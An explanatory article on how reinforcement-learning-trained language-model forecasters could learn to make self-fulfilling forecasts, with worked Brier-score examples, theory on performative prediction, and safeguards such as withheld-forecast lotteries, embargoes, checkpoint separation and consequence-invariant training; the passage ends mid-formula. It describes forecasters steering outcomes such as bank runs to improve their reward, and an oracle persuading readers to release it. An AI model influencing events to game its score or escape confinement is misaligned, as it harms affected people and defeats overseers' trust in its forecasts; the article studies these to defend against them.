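# Safeguards against forecasts influencing their own outcomes when AI forecasters are trained by reinforcement learning

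## How forecasting models are trained on real events, and how a forecast can change the event

Given a question such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates before June, a language model can look through the available evidence and return a probability. In 2025 and 2026 several groups trained models to forecast this way by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces answers, a formula gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. To calculate the reward for a forecast, the trainers find out whether the event happened and compare the forecast with the result.

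That comparison measures foresight only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. People who read a forecast may act on it and change what happens. The training algorithm receives only the forecast and the recorded outcome, so it can't distinguish a model that foresaw the event from one that helped cause it. An influence channel is any causal path from a model's forecast to the outcome that determines its reward, or to the record of that outcome. Six safeguards might close the channel, but they would reduce the training data or make the forecasts less useful.

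### The training cycle

The cycle starts with a question that will have a definite answer by a set date. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give an example dated 12 December 2023: will SpaceX launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024? The model may not use evidence that appeared after the question date. This question resolved "Yes" on 14 March 2024. Resolution means both the moment an answer is recorded and the procedure for finding it, which may be a person's judgement, a database query or another language model reading the news.

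Trainers need thousands of questions, so programs write most of them. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a setup in which a language model proposes three questions from each news article and a second model helps check them and choose among them.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole cycle live, on events that have not happened yet. The system collects material from 72 websites, turns it into yes-or-no questions and keeps 500 a day. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on 18 April. At 20:00 the model receives questions due to resolve the next day. It answers each question four times and must run at least one web search before answering. Language models choose their words with some randomness, so the four runs, called samples, differ in their searches, reasoning and final probabilities. At 20:30 the next day the system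 fetches the answers from the source websites, computes a reward for each stored sample and updates the model's parameters. Some answers are late or never come. Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at that hour, and the system discarded them.

The forecasting company Mantic separates research from forecasting, as described in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Search agents first gather information, which Mantic stores as a fixed prompt, and it trains only the model that turns the prompt into a probability. Like most published trainers, Mantic uses questions about past events. *OpenForecaster* explains that a trainer using future events would have to wait weeks for any useful signal.

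An operator that wants to sell or publish forecasts also releases them between sampling and resolution, meaning that it makes them available to someone who could still act on them. The parameter update does not require this step.

### Scoring a forecast and comparing samples

A forecaster might be asked whether a certain regional bank will suspend withdrawals within 30 days. The Brier score for its answer is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is the outcome, which is 1 if the bank suspends withdrawals and 0 if it stays open. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if the bank stays open and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it suspends withdrawals. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase its reward, so trainers use the negative of the Brier score, and the rewards for the 60% forecast are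 −0.36 and −0.16.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best, on average, by stating its true probability. If the true probability of suspension is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens that to 0.25. Other formulas, including the logarithmic score, have the same property. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on five such rules still differed in the errors they tended to make. Mantic preferred the Brier score because training was more stable with it, possibly because its values are bounded. Under all these rules, stating the true probability is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the forecaster cannot affect the event.

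A reward of −0.36 is little help in judging a forecast by itself, since some questions are harder than others. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of these training runs, therefore compares samples on the same question with one another. In the simplest version, each sample's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The update makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and samples with a negative one less likely. Here is the arithmetic for four samples on the bank question.

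| Sampled forecast | Reward if the bank stays open | Advantage | Reward if it suspends withdrawals | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | +0.115 | −0.81 | −0.285 |
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.085 | −0.64 | −0.115 |
| 30% | −0.09 | +0.035 | −0.49 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.36 | −0.235 | −0.16 | +0.365 |

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that this division encouraged overconfident forecasts near 0% and 100%. Mantic's later run leaves it out.

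In FutureWorld, the model's search queries count as its own actions, so when a sample scores well, the update makes its queries and reasoning more likely, as well as its final forecast. This is harmless while the actions only gather information, but it would matter a good deal if some of them could change the event.

### From forecast to reward

Suppose the operator releases the 60% forecast and a local newspaper prints it. Some depositors who read it decide not to wait and withdraw their savings. The bank was sound, but like any bank it has lent out most of its deposits and cannot pay everybody in the same week, so it suspends withdrawals. The system that resolves the question finds the news reports and records "Yes". The 60% sample then receives −0.16, the best reward in its group. It would have received −0.36, the worst, if nobody had read the forecast.

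A forecast can affect its own reward through five links: the forecast reaches a reader, the reader acts on it, the action affects the event, the event determines the recorded answer, and the recorded answer determines the reward. If any link is broken, the forecast can no longer earn a better reward by this route. When all five are intact, the update makes a high forecast more likely the next time a similar bank comes up. This can happen even if the model does not plan a bank run or represent its readers. Comparing the four samples within the group does not remove the effect, because all four are scored against the same outcome, which the released forecast helped to produce.

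A single forecast will rarely have this much effect. Most have few readers, and a more realistic effect is to shift the event's probability by about a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The concern is that a model could learn during training to push outcomes slightly in a consistent direction across many thousands of questions. Experiments are needed to test whether this would happen.

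A forecast can also make the event it predicts less likely. If the banking regulator reads the same newspaper and guarantees the deposits, the bank stays open despite the 60% forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict, and includes several examples of self-defeating predictions. A navigation system names the fastest route after a concert, the drivers all take it, and the route jams. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them and make the prediction wrong.

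Performative prediction, the name of that field, covers two cases. In the broader one, using a model changes the population it is later applied to, as when borrowers alter their finances to suit a bank's credit model. The narrower one is outcome performativity, which *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines as a task where the outcome depends causally on the prediction given for that instance. Examples include the bank run and a recession forecast that frightens investors, which Lee and colleagues mention. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical AI safety, also point to stock prices that rise because a trusted system said they would, and to prediction markets on whether a named person will find a partner, where a low probability might put people off.

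A forecast can change the recorded outcome without changing the event, for instance if newspapers repeat the forecast as news and the resolving system relies on those reports. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues keep the forecast hidden from their resolver, which is sensible but would not help if the articles themselves repeated a published forecast. A model with tools that can post messages, place trades or edit web pages can also act on the event or the record directly, without anyone reading its forecast.

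*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for AI predictors in general, called consequence-invariant training. The objective and the updates may depend only on a fixed dataset and the model's starting assumptions. The model's released answers may not generate training updates, and what happens after release may not affect the choice of later models. The last requirement is easy to overlook, but without it an operator could give no reward for released forecasts and still select for influence by keeping whichever saved version (checkpoint) had the best public record. The subject is still marginal among people who build forecasting systems, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback between deployed forecasts and outcomes among topics for future work.

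### Influence and information leaks

Forecasting researchers worry far more about another problem, information leaks, in which material from after the forecast date reaches a model during training or testing on past questions. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks in the evidence, such as a search result dated after the forecast, from leaks in the model's parameters, which arise when its original training text already contained the answer. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues took headlines only from before each forecast date. They then had a second model look for test questions whose articles still revealed later events, and dropped those questions.

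A model's score can rise without any gain in foresight if information from after the forecast date leaks to the model, or if the forecast influences the outcome. Preventing one of these problems can expose training to the other. Live questions cannot leak their answers because the answers do not exist yet, which Han and colleagues count among the advantages of their system. But live questions are also the only ones whose outcomes a forecast can influence. Training on old questions, such as who won last year's election, prevents influence but requires the trainer to guard against leaks again.

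The two faults also look different in testing. A model that relied on leaked answers does worse on open questions, while one that has learned to make influential forecasts may do very well on them, as long as people keep reading its forecasts, because those forecasts do match the recorded outcomes.

### Six safeguards

Each safeguard attacks the path at a particular place.

| Safeguard | Rule | Link it cuts |
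|---|---|---|
| Scoring only unreleased forecasts | No forecast that earns a reward ever goes to a reader | Forecast to reader |
| Scoring a random withheld share | A lottery keeps some forecasts back until resolution, and only those earn rewards | Forecast to reader for withheld forecasts; recorded answer to reward for released ones |
| Embargo | Publication waits until the question has resolved | Forecast to reader, for as long as action could still change the event |
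| Checkpoint separation | A frozen version of the model supplies the published forecasts while trainers update another | Forecast to reader, for the version in training |
| Excluding influenceable questions | Trainers drop questions whose outcome a released forecast could plausibly change | Action to event |
| Read-only tools | The model can search and read but cannot post, trade or send anything | The direct route from model to event or record |

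The lottery is an old idea in the theory of question-answering AI. Rubi and Johannes describe a version in which a small share of predictions stays hidden and the model learns only from those. They concede that it is slow, expensive and wasteful of information. Every safeguard in the table has some drawback. An embargo withholds forecasts from readers during the weeks when they would be most useful, and excluding questions leaves fewer for training.

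A hypothetical operator lets us compare these drawbacks on one scale. It opens 10,000 live questions a month, releases one forecast for each, and retrains its model monthly on the questions that have resolved. Each question resolves after 30 days. These numbers are invented, but the volume is plausible, since FutureWorld's 500 questions a day would come to about 9,650 a month after excluding those with no answer on time.

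Without a safeguard, each monthly update trains on 10,000 resolved questions, and readers get 10,000 forecasts in time to use them. If questions open evenly through the month, the ones used in an update are between 30 and 60 days old when it runs. Drawing more samples per question would not make up for lost questions, because every sample on a question is scored against the same outcome.

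## What theory says about rewarding forecasts that affect outcomes

When people react to a forecast, the event's probability depends on what the forecaster announces. Theorists describe this dependence with a response function, which gives the event's probability for each possible announcement. With a simple response function, we can work out which announcement scores best and compare it with an honest one.

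### A worked example

Suppose an event has probability *b* when nobody publishes a forecast, and announcing *p* moves the probability a fraction *k* of the way from *b* to *p*. The response function is then

*f*(*p*) = *b* + *k*(*p* − *b*).

The forecast has no influence if *k* is 0, and the event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces if *k* is 1. A forecast *p* is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it and reacted, meaning *f*(*p*) = *p*. For any *k* below 1, the only self-consistent forecast is *b*.

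The event happens with probability *f*, in which case the Brier score is (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the score is *p*². The expected score is therefore

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

On the right-hand side, (*p* − *f*)² is the forecaster's error, and *f*(1 − *f*) is the unpredictability of the event, which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. A forecaster without influence over the event can reduce only the error, but one with influence can also make the event more predictable, which may improve its score even if its error increases.

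Suppose a small company's shares are as likely to rise as to fall this week, so *b* = 0.5, and a forecaster has such a large following that *k* = 0.6.

| Announced chance of a rise | Chance of a rise afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.248 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The honest forecast of 50% gets the worst score. Announcing 100% is an exaggeration, since the shares then rise only 80% of the time, but its expected score is better, at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Announcing 0% drives the price down and scores just as well, so the forecaster gains equally by moving the price in either direction.

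A milder case is a council vote on a new stadium, with *b* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.2. Substituting the response function into the expected score gives

(1 − 2*k*)*p*² + [*k* − 2(1 − *k*)*b*]*p* + (1 − *k*)*b*.

If *k* is below ½, this curve has a lowest point, which we find by setting its derivative to zero:

*p* = *b* + *k*(*b* − ½)/(1 − 2*k*).

For the stadium vote, the best announcement is 0.7 + (0.2 × 0.2)/0.6, or about 76.7%. Announcing it changes the probability of approval to 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.067, or about 71.3%, and improves the expected score from 0.2100 to 0.2073. If *k* is above ½, the curve bends the other way and the best announcement is 0% or 100%, as with the shares.

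The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as influence weakens. With *k* = 0.03, raising the announcement from 70% to 100% would shift the vote by 0.9 percentage points, which seems about realistic for most published forecasts. The best announcement is then 70.6%, and the gain over honesty is 0.00004, about a seventieth of the gain at *k* = 0.2. In this model, a forecaster gains almost nothing from exaggerating if it has few readers, but a lot if a whole market follows it.

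### How far the best-scoring forecast strays from an honest one

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) allows response functions of any shape, not just straight lines. It assumes that the forecaster knows the function and maximises its expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster without influence does best only by reporting honestly. For every such rule, the paper shows that there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. Such cases exist even when a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the event's probability.

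These cases are typical. If we draw a smooth response function at random, from a distribution that doesn't single out special cases, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and score-maximising. The stadium vote shows why. If the forecaster slightly exaggerates an honest forecast of 70%, the penalty for the error grows with the square of the exaggeration, but the gain from making the vote more predictable grows in proportion to it. The honest forecast can be optimal only if the rate of that gain is exactly zero.

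Oesterheld and colleagues also prove bounds on the error. Let *L* be the steepest slope of the response function, which is *k* in the straight-line case. For a yes-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring announcement *p* and the resulting probability is at most *L* × |*p* − ½|, and so at most *L*/2. If *L* is below 1, the distance from *p* to the self-consistent forecast is at most *L* × |*p* − ½|/(1 − *L*). The stadium vote reaches both bounds, with a gap of 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053 and a distance from the self-consistent 70% of 0.053/0.8 = 0.067. If *L* were 0.02, moving the forecast from 0% to 100% would shift the event's probability by at most two percentage points, and the gap would be at most one point.

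These limits apply to error, but a forecaster can have a large influence without any error. If *k* = 1, every announcement is self-consistent, so announcing 100% makes the event certain and earns a perfect score of 0, and anyone checking the forecaster's record would find no errors.

A similar difficulty arises when there are several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects the probability of the run, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so it is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. In the same example, a forecast of 100% makes a run about 95% likely and has the best (lowest) expected score, 0.054.

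For yes-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes, if an upper limit on *L* is known. These rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. A model trained this way might forecast poorly near 50%. They prove that every rule achieving the same small error has this disparity, and that with three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even under the special rules, when several forecasts are self-consistent, a forecaster has a reason to favour one of them.

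These results apply to a forecaster that finds the forecast with the best expected score. Procedures that hold the event's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast, as some forms of repeated retraining do, can instead settle on self-consistent forecasts. The group-relative updates common in training AI forecasters compare several samples against one shared outcome. It isn't obvious from the theory which result these updates approach, so experiments are needed to find out.

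### Penalising exaggeration

Another approach is to keep the scoring rule and punish dishonesty separately. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an auditor to the model, who may discover after the forecast that the forecaster misreported and impose a penalty *c*. The chance of discovery rises with the distance between the announced forecast and *b*, the event's probability before any announcement.

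Chan proves that, under the straight-line response function, no strictly proper scoring rule makes *b* the best announcement unless *b* is 0, ½ or 1, however large the penalty for a failed audit. The chance of being caught is zero at the honest announcement and rises only gradually at first, so for a small enough exaggeration, the gain from influencing the event is always greater than the expected penalty.

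Audits shrink the exaggeration. For the stadium vote, an expected fine of (*p* − *b*)² would lower the best announcement from 76.7% to 72.5%, and a fine five times as large would lower it to 70.7%. The exception at ½ isn't reassuring either, because with the evenly balanced shares and no audit, 50% meets the usual mathematical condition for an optimum but is the worst announcement.

Chan proves the same result for a response function under which extreme forecasts make an event less certain. For instance, a candidate's supporters might stay home if they read that victory is assured. If the candidate would have had a 90% chance of winning without a published forecast, announcing 90% reduces the chance to about 64%, while announcing 78% makes 78% roughly correct. Chan would call 90% the honest answer because it matches the original probability. Oesterheld and colleagues would choose 78% because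 it remains true after publication, and 78% would be more useful to readers planning for election night. The two standards agree under the straight-line function, but in general an operator has to choose between them.

Chan does find a scheme under which reporting the original probability, *b*, is optimal. It pays the forecaster a constant amount whatever happens, so the forecast can affect only the fine for misreporting. A salaried analyst who faces dismissal for misreporting is in a similar position. But the auditor has to know something about *b*, which is what the forecaster was meant to supply, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The scheme also gives up outcome-based reward.

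### What a closed channel means

Changing the scoring formula leaves the forecaster's influence in place. The other option is to prevent that influence from affecting the reward, and causal diagrams can be used to describe this precisely. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams that show a system's decisions, its rewards and the other variables in its world. Arrows into a decision show what information the system has when it decides, and all other arrows show causal influence.

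For a forecasting model whose channel is closed, the arrows are these:

```
earlier events → evidence → forecast → reward
earlier events → outcome → recorded answer → reward
```

An open channel has all of those arrows and another route:

```
forecast → readers' actions → outcome → recorded answer → reward
```

A forecast always affects its reward directly, because the score has to depend on the forecast. To keep the forecast from also affecting its reward indirectly, developers have to remove every path between them that passes through the outcome or its record. The outcome is then the same whatever the model answers, and a proper scoring rule again gives the model its highest expected score for reporting the probability it believes.

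Everitt and colleagues diagram ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, with no arrow from the system's answer to the label because the answer doesn't affect the label. Adding that arrow makes self-fulfilling prophecies possible. In their example, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the company then goes bankrupt, and the system receives full reward. They also diagram a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded according to what would happen if nobody read its answer.

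Even in a closed diagram, a forecast may affect the world, because readers can act on it as long as their actions don't change the reward for that forecast. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained without the arrow to keep answering as if its answers had no effect, even after release, when they may have a large one. This prediction about how trained behaviour carries over depends on treating the system as an agent that pursues its training reward. They note that this view can overlook limited reasoning and unusual inputs.

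In diagrams of this kind, a missing arrow is a claim about the world that somebody has to check, and one overlooked reader of the forecast is enough to make it false. The arrows also don't show how strong an effect is. The diagram is the same for *k* = 0.03 and *k* = 0.6, although the incentives differ by a factor of thousands, so an operator needs an estimate of the response function to judge whether an open path matters.

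### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues extend the requirement from individual rewards to the whole training process. Their proposal, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a broad prior on a fixed collection of evidence.

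*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by LawZero, the research organisation developing the proposal, explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup. He can forecast accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor has the same perverse incentive if its training signal depends on the effects of its answers.

Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. For instance, an operator may not give the predictor extra reward because its forecast caused a result, even one that everyone agrees was good. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. It loses reward if it wrongly forecasts the effects of publishing a recession warning, but not because a recession follows.

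#### Released forecasts as interventions

To forecast its own effects, the predictor has to distinguish learning that a forecast was announced from setting the announcement. If we learn that a well-informed forecaster has announced an 80% chance of a bank run, we should suspect that the bank was already in trouble. If we instead imagine setting the announcement to 80% regardless of the evidence, we learn nothing about the bank's past, and the announcement can affect only what happens next. Statisticians call setting a value this way an intervention and write it do(·). Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat its released forecasts as interventions, and they don't allow any training signal to flow back through those forecasts.

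The scaffold, which is separate code around the predictor, then selects the forecast to publish. It applies the self-consistency condition again, searching for a number *q* such that the predictor still outputs *q* after accounting for the publication of *q*. For the stadium vote, the only solution is 70%. For the newspaper's bank there are three, and the scaffold must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. Choosing the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm, for example, would favour 10%. The choice affects the world, but people can inspect the rule behind it, which they couldn't do if the model had learned to make the choice during training.

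The scaffold can also withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified by at least a set threshold, compared with withholding it. The scaffold queries the predictor for the size of this increase. Readers may therefore get no forecast on the kind of question where one would matter most.

#### Choosing a checkpoint

The rule also applies to choosing between saved versions of the model, or checkpoints. Suppose an operator publishes forecasts from one checkpoint for a month and from another the next month, on 10,000 questions each, and keeps the one with the better record. If every question is like the stadium vote, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.2100, and an exaggerated forecast of 76.7% has an expected score of 0.2073. Treating the outcomes as independent, the checkpoint with the exaggerated forecasts would have the better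 record about 81% of the time. If the questions were instead like the evenly balanced shares, a checkpoint that always forecast 100% would have the better record practically every time.

Bengio and colleagues therefore ban choosing checkpoints by error measured after deployment, and permit only measures calculated from the fixed dataset. This rules out the operator's most natural test, the model's performance in public use. The operator may still add the observed events to a larger dataset for a later training run, which treats them as ordinary evidence about the world. Otherwise, a forecasting service would gradually be unable to train on more and more events, because it would have to exclude every event it had published a forecast about.

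#### A mathematical test for indifference

Formally, if training is consequence-invariant, swapping possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, while keeping the past fixed, must not change which predictor training favours. Otherwise, the training process would favour some futures over others.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step up or down each turn. If the released forecast gives an upward step a probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the step's true probability. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. It could steer the number to +10 by forecasting a 75% chance of an upward step whenever the number was lower and 25% whenever it was higher. An invariant predictor can't use this strategy, because up and down are mirror images here and it would have to pull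 the number equally towards −10. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has.

### What Bengio and colleagues prove, and what they assume

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior satisfies their invariance condition. Real training never reaches the exact posterior, so they also bound the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor on the way. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its forecasts, even with the scaffold's check in place, would raise the odds of the specified harm beyond a limit. The bound is

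probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. To take invented numbers, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The proof takes a few lines of algebra if we assume that *C* exists, but it doesn't show that either *R* or *C* is small.

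The case for a small *R* rests on dangerous predictors being rare. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that need many coordinated mistakes, such as a chatbot's safety check wrongly approving 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful mistakes tend to occur together. They suggest testing the claim by searching for dangerous predictors among models with similar training loss. Finding many would refute it, but a search that found none would not prove it.

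This qualification is serious for forecasting because a single simple tendency, such as exaggerating every probability above 50%, can produce thousands of mistakes in the same direction. Overconfident forecasters are common. The rarity argument may be persuasive for an elaborate deception, but it gives little reassurance about a small, uniform push across many questions. Protection against that kind of push has to come from the rule against rewarding consequences.

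The case for a small *C* depends on the rule against consequence-dependent training signals. If nothing in training favours harmful consequences, any concentration of dangerous predictors must come from an accidental correlation with something training does select for, such as a good fit to the data. This is plausible, and Bengio and colleagues suggest testing it by searching for dangerous predictors among models with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. Exactly how the rule relates to the formal invariance condition is also an open question.

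The argument also assumes that the prior and the dataset are neutral, meaning that nobody has selected the evidence to make honest predictions cause a particular result. The scaffold's check must be adequate over a whole series of releases, because the acceptable risks from individual forecasts could add up to an unacceptable one. The argument does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors.

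Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for a system but do not report having built one. They have no finished method for preparing the dataset, which must separate established facts from records of what somebody claimed. Their predictor also would not start from a pretrained language model. LawZero acknowledges that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. An operator could follow the rules on updates and checkpoints now with an ordinary language model, which would remove the direct reward for influence. But the operator could not claim the safety bound, because the bound depends on a training target and a scaffold that the operator would not have.

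## Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

An operator can keep the forecasts it scores away from readers by running a training stream whose forecasts it never releases, or by running a public service, withholding a random share of its forecasts and scoring only those. Neither method requires the operator to know how readers would have reacted.

### A training stream without readers

FutureWorld's daily cycle would qualify as a stream of this kind as long as nobody saw the stored forecasts before the next evening.

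Every resolved question in the stream counts towards training. If the hypothetical operator put all 10,000 of its monthly questions into the stream, it would have as much training data as before but nothing to publish. More plausibly, it would keep publishing forecasts on the original questions and write another 10,000 for the stream, which would roughly double the work of writing, answering and resolving questions.

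The two sets of questions have to concern different events. Suppose the public service forecasts whether a bank will suspend withdrawals within 30 days, and the stream includes a question about whether it will do so within 60. Nobody reads the 60-day forecast, but readers of the 30-day forecast could start a run that settles both questions. The same model probably gives both a high probability or both a low one, so the 30-day forecast's influence would improve the 60-day forecast's score.

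Keeping the events apart may leave the model poorly trained for the questions readers care about, which are mostly about elections, interest rates and wars. If the public service covers those, the stream gets what is left, such as local temperatures and minor football matches, and a model trained on football may not be good at forecasting central bank decisions. With a lottery, the operator trains on a random sample of the questions that readers ask.

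### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the lottery in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for a far more capable system, an AI that can only answer questions but is clever enough to talk its readers into releasing it from confinement. They assumed that at least one possible answer would succeed. Their counterfactual oracle has no reason to look for that answer, because it gets no reward when people read what it writes.

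Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. A program then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle receives zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is therefore

reward = *I* × *S*,

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the score under a proper scoring rule.

Let *e* be the chance that the system hides the answer, and let *b* be the event's probability when it does. With the negative Brier score as *S*, the expected reward for a forecast *p* is

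*e* × −[(*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)] + (1 − *e*) × 0.

The forecast can't change *e*, because a lottery sets it, or *b*, because *b* applies only when nobody has read the forecast. It can change only the error (*p* − *b*)², which is smallest at *p* = *b*. The best forecast is therefore the event's probability given that nobody reads the forecast. For a quantity such as a company's profit, it is the expected value under the same condition.

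For the evenly balanced shares, announcing 100% scored better than an honest 50% when readers saw the forecast. Under a 5% lottery, the expected reward is −0.05 × 0.25 = −0.0125 for the honest forecast and −0.05 × 0.5 = −0.025 for announcing 100%. Exaggerating therefore doubles the expected loss, regardless of how many people follow the forecaster.

### Conditions on the lottery

The derivation holds only if the draw doesn't depend on the forecast's content. Suppose the operator prefers to release confident forecasts because they attract readers. A released forecast isn't scored and gets a reward of zero, which is the best possible reward under the negative Brier score. A model could therefore gain by sounding confident to get its forecast released.

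The prompt also mustn't show whether a question has been drawn for scoring. If it did, the model could learn to be accurate on the scored questions while nothing in training shaped its answers to the rest. Drawing lots after the system has stored the forecasts avoids this, because any question might still be scored when the model answers it.

The operator has to make one draw for all the samples on a question. If the operator in the bank example drew lots for each sample separately, it might release the 60% forecast and hide the other three. It would then score those three against an outcome that the released forecast had helped to produce. The released forecast would get a reward of zero, the highest in its group whether or not the bank survived, so the update would make the model more likely to give that forecast. If one draw covers the whole group, every sample on a released question gets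 zero, so all the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on the update. Leaving released questions out of training works equally well.

Related questions also need a joint draw, for the same reason as the 30-day and 60-day bank questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow one draw to cover several questions, with the scores added together. They also warn against asking a second oracle a hidden question if people will read its answer.

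Scoring has to be automatic. A program stores the forecast, gets the outcome from a source the operator chose in advance, and calculates the score. An employee who checks the withheld forecasts for mistakes is a reader, and if she trades on one, that forecast can influence its own outcome.

The program must also be able to find an outcome when nobody has read the forecast. Suppose a hospital asks whether a new treatment will work, and would test it only after a favourable forecast. If the lottery hides the forecast, the hospital never runs the test, so there is no outcome to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the hospital would have to test the treatment anyway.

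### What withholding costs

With a 5% lottery, the hypothetical operator releases 9,500 forecasts a month and scores the other 500. If a training run needs 2,100 scored questions, the operator takes 4.2 months to open them, then waits another 30 days for the last questions to resolve. If it could score every forecast, it would open 2,100 questions in about six days.

| Share withheld | Scored forecasts a month | Released forecasts a month | Months to open 2,100 scored questions |
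|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 21 |
| 5% | 500 | 9,500 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.42 |

Another drawback is that the data is old. When the 5% run starts, its oldest question is more than five months old, and the model that answered it may be several versions behind the current one. The operator could ask the current model the old questions, but the answers would be public by then, so the operator would have to keep them from leaking to the model.

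This gives the operator a randomised experiment, because it can compare outcomes on withheld and released questions, but the experiment would be weak. Suppose half the forecasts are above 50%, and 70% of those events happen. With one month of data, the estimated difference between the withheld and released groups would have a standard error of about three percentage points. Detecting a one-percentage-point shift would take about three years.

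*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that uses a model of the world to work out which answer would be most accurate if the people in that model saw only a blank screen. It then shows this answer to its real readers, so no real answers need to be hidden.

The oracle has to learn what happens after a blank screen, but real readers never see one. Holtman points out that randomly withholding answers supplies this data. The oracle could also learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them just as little about the event. Either way, the design needs a separate planning step in which the system makes its forecast as if the screen were blank. Ordinary outcome-based training only rewards forecasts that scored well, so an operator using it would have to actually withhold some.

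### How medical statisticians size the withheld group

Medicine has the same trade-off. Doctors use formulas called risk scores to estimate a patient's chance of an illness. A high score for blood clots may lead a doctor to prescribe drugs for high blood pressure, which make a clot less likely. If statisticians refit the score to the records of these treated patients, they will underestimate the danger of high blood pressure.

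Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients according to ordinary good practice, and statisticians fit the next version of the score only to these patients' records. Patients who received a score and happened to go untreated are not an adequate substitute. Similarly, a forecasting service can't rely on training on released forecasts that everyone seems to have ignored, because the forecasts people ignore are not a random sample.

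To choose the size of the group, they minimise the total cost

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*).

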